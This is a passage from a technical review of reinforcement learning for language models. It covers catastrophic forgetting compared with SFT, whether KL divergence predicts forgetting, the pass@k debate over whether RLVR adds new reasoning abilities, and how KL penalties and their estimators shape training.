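Two differences from SFT could explain why reinforcement learning moves a model less. It trains on the model's own responses, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry questions to separate the two effects.

| Objective | Source of responses | Learns from wrong answers? | Divergence at equal accuracy |
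|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model during training | Yes | Smaller |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model during training | No | Smaller |
| SimPO | Fixed data from other models | Yes | Larger |
| SFT | Fixed data from other models | No | Larger |

1–0 Reinforce trains only on the model's correct responses, while SimPO raises the probability of a correct response relative to an incorrect one. The two on-policy methods also forgot less, so forgetting depended on where the responses came from, not on whether training included incorrect ones.

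Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). On Countdown, SFT raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs.

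One of their comparisons is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. In "Self-SFT", they sampled responses from the base model once, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data). These samples come from the nearest perfect policy, so the model should barely have moved. But Self-SFT moved the smaller models much further than GRPO did and caused severe forgetting.

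A likely reason is that a few samples can't represent a distribution over long texts. Chen and colleagues drew five responses per prompt, and the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to those five, even though the base model may have given each of them very little. ParityMNIST has only ten possible outputs, so a sample of labels represents their distribution far better. Drawing new responses at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting to little or none, which suggests that the samples need to come from a recent version of the model but needn't be redrawn at every step.

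### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose an empirical law that KL(base‖tuned) on the new task predicts how much a model forgets of its old tasks, whatever the training method. In ParityMNIST, the results of every method fell on a single curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL(tuned‖base) did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of change in the network's weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, KL(base‖tuned) had an R² of 0.71, and the researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates.

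They do not explain why a change on chemistry questions should predict a loss in programming. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound that uses the divergence on the old task's prompts instead. Pinsker's inequality gives a simple bound of this kind. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence on the old task is D nats per response, the average score can fall by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the loss to 10 percentage points, but above 2 nats the inequality no longer limits the loss. The divergence on the new task guarantees a limit on the old task's loss only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

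Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smaller models and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(base‖tuned) and forgetting. Each cell below gives the divergence, then the average percentage-point drop on other tasks.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
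| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model that moved further forgot less in four of the six rows. The same divergence can have very different effects on different tasks. GRPO moved Llama by 70.6 on Countdown without any loss, while Self-SFT moved Qwen by only 3.0 on MMLU, and Qwen lost 14 points. Pooling tasks with such different ranges weakens the correlation. On a logarithmic scale, the same 18 values correlate at about 0.62.

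Other tests from 2026 also gave mixed results. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate in GRPO runs. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, KL(base‖tuned) tracked the rise in loss on earlier training data better than the learning rate or the size of the weight changes did. It tracked benchmark scores less consistently, and in Qwen3 models there was no consistent link. There was little forgetting to predict in those models, whose average score on six other benchmarks rose slightly after training at the best learning rates.

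Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on documents containing new facts. Divergence correlated moderately and positively with forgetting on one set of documents and often negatively on the other, though each correlation was calculated from only six points. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as models moved further from their starting points, but larger models lost less.

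In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a result that conflicts with the law. A version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skills than an SFT version, despite a larger KL(base‖tuned). This isn't a direct test of the law, because they measured the divergence on old tasks rather than the new one and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model. But it shows that a model can change its outputs considerably on old tasks and still perform them well.

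KL divergence from the reference policy distinguishes models trained with reinforcement learning from those trained with typical SFT fairly reliably, but it is a poor predictor of how much a particular model has forgotten.

### The learning rate

SFT can also cause little forgetting if developers choose its settings to preserve old skills. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with different learning rates and batch sizes. The gentler of two SFT settings scored 1.0 percentage point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on old ones. Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU was one of the cases where Chen and colleagues had found severe forgetting. A gentler version of SFT matched GRPO's accuracy there with essentially no loss on other tasks.

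Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues may have got a different result partly because they used smaller batches, which allow more updates in each pass through the data. They did not measure the divergence from the base model, so SFT with a low learning rate may forget less because it moves the model less. They also found that on-policy training still had some advantage on legal questions, where a method that uses the model's own responses to learn from demonstrations gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, compared with 23.3 and 9.9 for SFT.

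In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the effect of which model writes the training text. They trained one-billion-parameter Llama students to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, using text written by either the student or the teacher. The choice of writer made little difference to average scores on other tasks compared with the learning rate. Those scores changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times as high.

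This result does not rule out the mechanism in "RL's Razor". In distillation, the student's target is the teacher's distribution even when the student writes the text, whereas in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the target is the model's own distribution without the failures. The experiment shows that sampling from the model is not enough to prevent forgetting when the target differs from the model's own distribution and the steps are large. In self-distillation, a copy of the model with extra information acts as the teacher. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that this can produce a policy further from the base model than the nearest policy with the same success rate, even when training is on-policy.

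### Near and distant solutions

A model that stays close to its starting point under reinforcement learning may still have been able to learn a more distant solution. In ParityMNIST, SFT taught the same network to answer 0 for every even digit. Reinforcement learning rewarded every even answer equally, so it did not favour 0. If the reward had accepted only 0, a base model that gave that answer a fifth of the time would have produced at least one success in 97% of groups of 16 attempts. GRPO would have had plenty of successes to reinforce, and the policy would have had to move by up to 1.61 nats.

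Reinforcement learning moves a model further when the reward requires it. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the new target was fairly close, an objective that imitates reinforcement learning shifted the second curve and left the first almost intact. As they moved the target further away, the policy began to lose the old curve.

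A model's default behaviour can also survive on-policy training even when the model could easily learn the alternative. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher model to reason in Spanish and trained a student model that reasoned in English to match it. The student mostly kept reasoning in English when it learned from its own text by minimising KL(student‖teacher), probably because the teacher still continued English text in English. When they changed the source of the text, the direction of the divergence or both, the student switched almost completely to Spanish.

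## Does a small divergence mean that the model learned nothing new?

A small divergence doesn't mean that a model learned nothing new. A divergence of about 4 nats from the base model is enough to raise the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 attempts to one in two. Researchers disagree about how often RLVR makes changes like this, partly because their evidence conflicts and partly because they use the word "new" in different senses.

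### Three meanings of "new"

In the strictest sense, a response is new if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero, which places it outside the model's support. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every token some positive probability, so almost no text is new in this sense. If KL(π‖π_ref) is finite, however large, the fine-tuned model also gives such responses zero probability.

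A response can also be new in practice, because the base model produces it too rarely for anyone to see it. Raising a correct solution from one in 10,000 to 50% requires at least

0.5 ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9999) = 4.26 − 0.35 ≈ 3.91 nats.

Given 256 attempts, the base model would have a 2.5% chance of solving the problem at least once, while the tuned model would almost certainly solve it. Always using an opening phrase that the base model used in one response out of 50 would also produce a divergence of 3.91 nats, because ln 50 is 3.91. The divergence alone therefore doesn't show whether a model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before or just uses a particular phrase more often.

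The divergence on a particular problem limits how rare its solution can have been under the reference policy. But researchers usually report an average over many problems, which can hide a large change on a few of them.

Finally, a solution can be a new combination of known steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole solution about once in 9,500 attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 93.3%, the model completes the solution half the time. Each step adds 0.64 nats of divergence, for a total of 6.4. This is more than the minimum needed to succeed half the time, because training also improves the later steps of attempts that have already gone wrong. If we compared the two models step by step, we would see only choices that the base model already made often. Token-by-token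 comparisons of real models mostly show the same pattern.

### The pass@k dispute

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. When each model had one attempt per problem, the RLVR models solved more, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. The base models could also already sample the reasoning found in the RLVR models' responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR models' reasoning abilities come from their base models and are limited by them.

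A base model can overtake its trained version as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training raises the success rate on the easy one from 50% to 95% but lowers it on the hard one from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.6%. But pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, because the trained model would usually fail the hard problem in all 256 attempts.

Reweighting towards correct responses can't produce this pattern by itself. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k can't fall at any k if training multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor and scales down the incorrect ones. The policy nearest to the base model changes the probabilities in this way. When the base model overtakes the trained one, training must have made correct responses less likely on some problems, but the trained model may still have become able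 to solve others.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) develops a statistical test for these reversals and similarly attributes them to how training redistributes probability across problems, rather than to an absolute ceiling on the base model's ability. It also cites Zhou's (2026) explanation that the rare correct attempts at some problems don't appear in the small groups used for training. In the key-and-hammer experiment, the probability of the rare action similarly fell in runs where the model seldom tried it.

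A model can lose rare solutions with very little increase in KL(π‖π_ref). Lowering a success rate from 1% to 0.1% requires only 0.007 nats, and eliminating the successes altogether requires only 0.01. A small divergence therefore doesn't rule out either losing or gaining rare solutions.

### Counting gained and lost problems

An average score can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem. They gave each base model and its trained version the same number of attempts and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on most mathematics problems and 1,024 or 2,048 on most others. The OLMo comparison covered only mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

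| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
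| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. A problem that both models rarely solve can count as a gain or a loss by chance, but chance should produce about as many gains as losses. It can't plausibly explain 163 losses against 36 gains, though it could explain the 23 losses and 16 gains for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

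A model can lose the ability to solve more problems as training continues. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO for 300 steps and tested it on a set of olympiad problems. After 30 steps, it solved 13 problems that it hadn't solved before training, but no longer solved 22 that it had. By the end, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88% to 80%.

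Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did better on this measure than DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, when each was used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. SFT kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, one of the six, DAPO solved 41% of problems with a single attempt and SFT solved 36%, but with 256 attempts SFT solved 67% and DAPO 55%. The SFT examples may have supplied methods that the model rarely found by itself. Reinforcement learning is better at preserving skills on unrelated tasks, but it evidently can still lose rare solutions to the kind of problem used in training.

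### How many attempts are enough?

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 44% chance of failing 8,192 times in a row. That many failures therefore can't show that a solution has zero probability. Wu and colleagues calculate that they put the success rate below about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. In general, n failures put the upper limit at roughly 3/n, so a claim that a model never solved a problem needs to include the number of attempts.

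The sampling method also affects this limit. In these tests, a top-p cutoff of 0.95 removed the least likely tokens at every position. The base model could therefore never produce a solution that depended on one of those tokens during the tests, even though its full distribution gives that solution a positive probability.

A model is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck when it has many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 25 for version 1 of ProRL. The base model's two failures show that it wasn't guessing uniformly, but some of its correct answers may still have come from faulty reasoning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers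 can distort results with so many attempts.

### ProRL's long training runs

ProRL is a recipe for unusually long reinforcement-learning runs, and its developers reported that it expands the set of problems a model can solve. It starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned reasoning from a larger one. Version 2 trained the model for 3,000 steps in total on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference policy. Several of ProRL's developers also wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

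In the counts above, version 2 solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. These were test problems, so the model didn't need to find their solutions by chance during training. It could have applied skills it learned on other problems.

Separate tests of version 1 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, show how differently the two models' success rates can grow with more attempts:

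| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Moving boxes (boxnet) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

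On the dice task, the base model solved 36% of the problems within 256 attempts and all of them within 8,192. A researcher who stopped at 256 would have concluded that only ProRL could solve the other 64%. On the graph task, the trained model solved 88% of the problems on its first attempt, while the base model needed thousands of attempts to reach a similar figure. Even if every solution was already in the base model's support, the training made a large practical difference.

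ProRL kept its lead on boxnet up to 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could often carry out individual operations but rarely combined them into a complete, correct answer. If so, ProRL's solutions would be new combinations of known steps, but they didn't test this directly. The lead could also reflect ProRL's ability to give answers in the required format. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data, while the base model often wrote answers that the checker couldn't read. The researchers clarified the instructions and converted several kinds of answer before comparing the models, but this may not have removed all of ProRL's formatting advantage.

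### Training that raised pass@k

Some training runs have increased the number of problems that models solve even with many attempts. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics using responses from an older copy of the model, which they updated every 50 steps. Their method adjusts the model π until, for each response y,

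β ln[π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)] ≈ r(x, y) − V(x),

where π_old is the older copy, r is the reward and V(x) is a baseline calculated from the group's rewards. This keeps the model near the latest copy, but nothing in the objective keeps it near the original model.

On average over four sets of competition problems, the trained model beat its starting version at every k from 1 to 256, and on one set its lead grew as k increased. A version trained with GRPO also improved on the starting model across a wide range of k, so using older responses can't fully explain why the results differ from those of Yue and colleagues. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish in time, because training limited responses to 16,384 tokens. This is less likely to explain a similar result in programming, where training raised pass@k, measured with 20 attempts per problem, for a 14-billion-parameter model that had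 64,000 tokens per response in the test.

A teacher can also supply solutions that the base model rarely finds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, then adds guidance from a teacher on those problems before applying reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because the teacher provides new information, this shows that the whole procedure can get past the base model's practical limit, but not that reinforcement learning alone could.

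### Rare moves in chess

In chess, researchers can measure how likely a correct step was before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The researchers estimated the probability of every legal move in each position by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

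On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. This strengthening of wrong moves helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models, and sometimes fell slightly, while pass@1 rose.

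The researchers also tested whether training had only sharpened the model's distribution, meaning that it had raised every move's probability to the same power and rescaled. The distribution did become sharper on average, but the best-fitting power varied greatly between positions, so no single power described the change well.

A move with a probability just below 5% would appear about once in 20 attempts, but a solution made of several such moves can be very rare. If a puzzle needs three moves and training raises the probability of each from 4% to 40%, the chance of a complete solution rises from one in about 15,600 to one in 16. After training, the models considered more alternatives at each point but didn't search much deeper, and they still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

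### Finishing, reliability and reach

A higher score may come from writing shorter answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, and divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the change from completing more or fewer answers within the token limit. Reliability is the change from being right more or less often in completed answers. Reach is the trained model's gain on problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's gain on problems that the trained model finished but got wrong in all eight.

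Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for 0.30 × 0.55, or 16.5 percentage points of the gain, and reliability accounts for 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the changes in physics and mathematics scores came from whether the models finished their answers within the limit. With more tokens, the starting models caught up on many of these problems. On problems where the trained models had done better at the 4,000-token limit, they had scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models' score rose to 80% when they had 64,000 tokens.

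Most of the models were trained with longer limits, under which their starting models already finished at least 93% of their answers. At those limits, the physics gain came mainly from reliability. Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and just five held up. In 121 of them, the starting model got 56 more attempts and solved 87 of the problems. Of the remaining 34 cases, 22 no longer counted when Yang generated new responses from both models, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. That left three, and a separate check of the other 23 cases found two more. Two of the five belonged to version 2 of ProRL.

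Yang confirmed ten reasoning steps that appeared in a trained model's correct answer but not in the starting model's incorrect one. The starting model produced nine of them in other responses. This suggests that training made the models better at using and combining steps they could already produce.

Several design choices limit what Yang could detect. With only eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would fail all eight about 43% of the time. All 20 models started from models that could already reason at length, so training a less capable base model might add more. The main physics set included only problems that another eight-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve. On a harder set without this restriction, two recipes that give the model hints or partial solutions during training had the highest net reach. Of their 19 clearest wins, 13 held up on closer reading.

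The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it ran out of tokens in any of its eight attempts. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise net reach to 6.7 percentage points for version 2 of ProRL but leave most of the others below 2.

### Agents that search in several steps

When a task requires a model to gather information in sequence, more attempts can't make up for a missing step. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director and then use that name in a second search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced pass@(k,T) to measure both kinds of limit. This metric is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction, such as searches.

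Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, using either GRPO or SFT on expert examples, then tested it on 100 questions that required two dependent searches. With one attempt, the base model scored 36% and the GRPO model 34%. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds, the GRPO model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. Compared with the base model, GRPO gained five questions and lost one, whereas SFT gained three and lost seven.

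The experiment doesn't establish Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning made the agent able to solve questions that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. Sixty-four failures on a question show with 95% confidence only that the base model's success rate is below about 4.6%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than SFT is stronger, because nine questions were solvable only by the GRPO model and one only by the SFT model. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

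Both the base and GRPO models stopped improving substantially after two rounds of searching, so training hadn't taught the agent to carry out longer searches. The GRPO model also kept a wide variety of search sequences, averaging 45 different ones in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 15 for the SFT model. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, meaning that training favoured existing search strategies that more often led to correct answers. If they are right, the model could have gained new abilities in the practical sense, but not solutions outside the base model's support.

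All these comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, including the Unique Games Conjecture (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026), but those proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with pre-training or large-scale search.

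## Does a KL penalty keep a model at its default behaviour?

A KL penalty keeps a model at its default behaviour only if the penalty is large compared with the reward for changing. At the strengths common in reasoning recipes, the policy that scores best on reward minus penalty almost always shows the rewarded behaviour, even if the base model rarely did. A weak penalty can still slow training towards that policy. Many recent recipes have dropped the KL penalty.

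### The best policy under a penalty

With a penalty, training maximises

J(π) = average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref),

so β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. For each prompt x, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy multiplies the reference's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results.

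Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, proves this by measuring how far any policy π is from π\*. Substituting the formula for π\* into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π‖π\*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (average reward)/β + ln Z(x).

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, J is highest when KL(π‖π\*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

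If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every passing response gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every failing response gets a factor of 1. A reference that succeeds with probability p therefore leads to a best policy that succeeds with probability q, where

q/(1 − q) = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

The penalty strength determines the factor by which the odds of success are multiplied. The table shows the best policy's success rate for several starting success rates.

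| Starting success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 95.7% | Over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 2.7 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

Raising the probability of the rewarded behaviour from 1% to 99.6% requires a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1, this adds a penalty of 0.46 and increases expected reward by almost 1. At β = 1, reaching even 50% would add a penalty of 1.6 and increase expected reward by only 0.49, so the best policy stays near its default.

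Many reasoning recipes use far weaker penalties than these. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one of the first open reasoning models, gives a β of 0.001. With a reward of 1 for success, the best policy would multiply the odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so the penalty hardly restricts it.

### Choosing β

The same β has different effects on different models and problems. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% success requires a β of 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target first, estimating the base model's success rate from a batch of samples, and calculating β from the two. With a single β, the success rate still varies by problem. At β = 0.2, the best policy solves a problem 94% of the time if the base model solves it 10% of the time, but 13% of the time if the base model solves it once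 in a thousand attempts.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns −1 instead of 0, the gap between them doubles, so a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.05 did with the original rewards.

In early work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences, β varied during training. According to Lambert, the developers chose a target divergence, and a controller raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%. Runs with different random seeds ended at about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. Developers now mostly use a small fixed β or no KL penalty.

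### When the network can't match the best policy

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the base model's variety, because π\* keeps the relative probabilities of all passing responses. A network that can't represent π\* may lose that variety. The difference in J between two policies is the difference in their success rates minus β times the difference in their KL divergences from the reference. At β = 0.01, a policy that succeeds one percentage point more often scores better even if it is almost one nat further from the reference.

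Dymetman demonstrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first and last symbols match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't compare the last symbol with the first. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The other six passing sequences make up about half of the base model's successes.

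Real language models can read all the preceding text, so this toy model exaggerates their limits. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem. Still, the toy model shows that a small penalty can fail to preserve variety even when training reaches the best policy available to the network.

### How a weak penalty slows learning

In the earlier case where a single logit θ controls one behaviour, the penalty multiplies the expected update by

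1 − β(θ − θ_ref),

where θ_ref is the logit's starting value. The factor begins at 1 and reaches zero at the best policy. With β = 0.1, raising the behaviour from 0.1% to 50% takes about 1,150 units of time instead of 1,013. The delay is small because training spends most of its time near the start, where the penalty is weakest.

Real training is noisier than this calculation. When every attempt in a group fails, only the penalty affects the update, and it pulls the model back towards the reference, which can undo part of what the model learned from its last rare success. This may be why runs with a strong penalty needed about one and a half times as many successful groups in the key-and-hammer experiment.

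The KL penalty does the most harm when a task depends on a few choices that are unfamiliar to the model. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers up to a certain length by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, rewarding only correct final answers.

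The model failed mainly at a few "critical tokens", where it had to process the extra digit but tended to continue as if the number were shorter. A mistake at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer. The model was also less certain at these tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, its certainty was 0.33 below its average at other tokens after training on numbers of up to three digits, and 0.13 below after training on up to seven.

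Vassoyan and colleagues therefore weighted the penalty at each token by the base model's certainty, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 10, a token with a certainty of 0.99 keeps 90% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.7 keeps only 3%. The model can then explore at tokens where the base model is uncertain without losing the parts of the procedure it has already learned.

They tested this on a model that had learned seven-digit addition and now had to add eight-digit numbers. It learned much better with the weighted penalty than with the uniform one. The probability of the right choice at two critical tokens rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but often fell back to where it had started under the uniform one.

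The method helps little where the base model is confidently wrong, because the penalty stays close to full strength there. The experiment also covers only one small model and one simple task. But RLVR changes larger models mostly at positions where the base model is uncertain, so a uniform penalty may hinder them too.

In June 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a KL penalty can keep a model's written reasoning near its default while its final answers change.

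### How the estimator changes the gradient

The formula for π\* assumes that training follows the true gradient of the penalty, which many implementations don't do. Training code estimates the divergence and either subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, which training minimises. Shah and colleagues show that in either case, an estimator with the correct average can still produce the wrong update.

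The model affects the average divergence through which tokens it samples and through the estimator's value for each token. The true gradient includes both effects, but putting the estimate in the reward captures only the first, and putting it in the loss captures only the second. For k1, the log ratio, the second effect averages to zero, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.

Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two tokens, while the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. With β = 1, putting the k1 estimator in the reward subtracts 0.59 when the model samples the common token and adds 1.61 when it samples the rare one, so training restores the balance. The k3 estimator subtracts 0.14 for the common token and 2.39 for the rare one, so training makes the rare token even rarer and moves the model further from the reference. Both estimators average 0.37 nats,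 which is the true KL divergence.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination:

| Estimator | Placement | Average effect on the update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | None, but adds noise | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) at each token | Stable |

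GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so its penalty acts, token by token, like the KL divergence in the opposite direction. That divergence hardly depends on how rare a behaviour was at the start. In the one-logit case with β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, a behaviour settles at 90% whether it starts at one in a million or at 1%. Under the true penalty, it would settle at 2.2% and 99.6% respectively.

In the experiments, putting k1 in the reward gave better results than putting k3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Smaller values of β gave better results with both methods.

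*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction for k3 in the loss. Without it, the gradient can be very large when a sampled token is much less likely under the current model than under the reference. If the reference gives a token 50% and the current model gives it 0.1%, k3 pushes the token's log probability up with a weight of about 500. The correction multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current model's probability to that of the model that wrote the response. This ratio is 1 for a fresh sample, but its gradient accounts for how updating the model changes which tokens it samples. In the example, the correction reduces the weight to about 6, the natural logarithm of 500.

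### Why a small penalised divergence can hide lost behaviours

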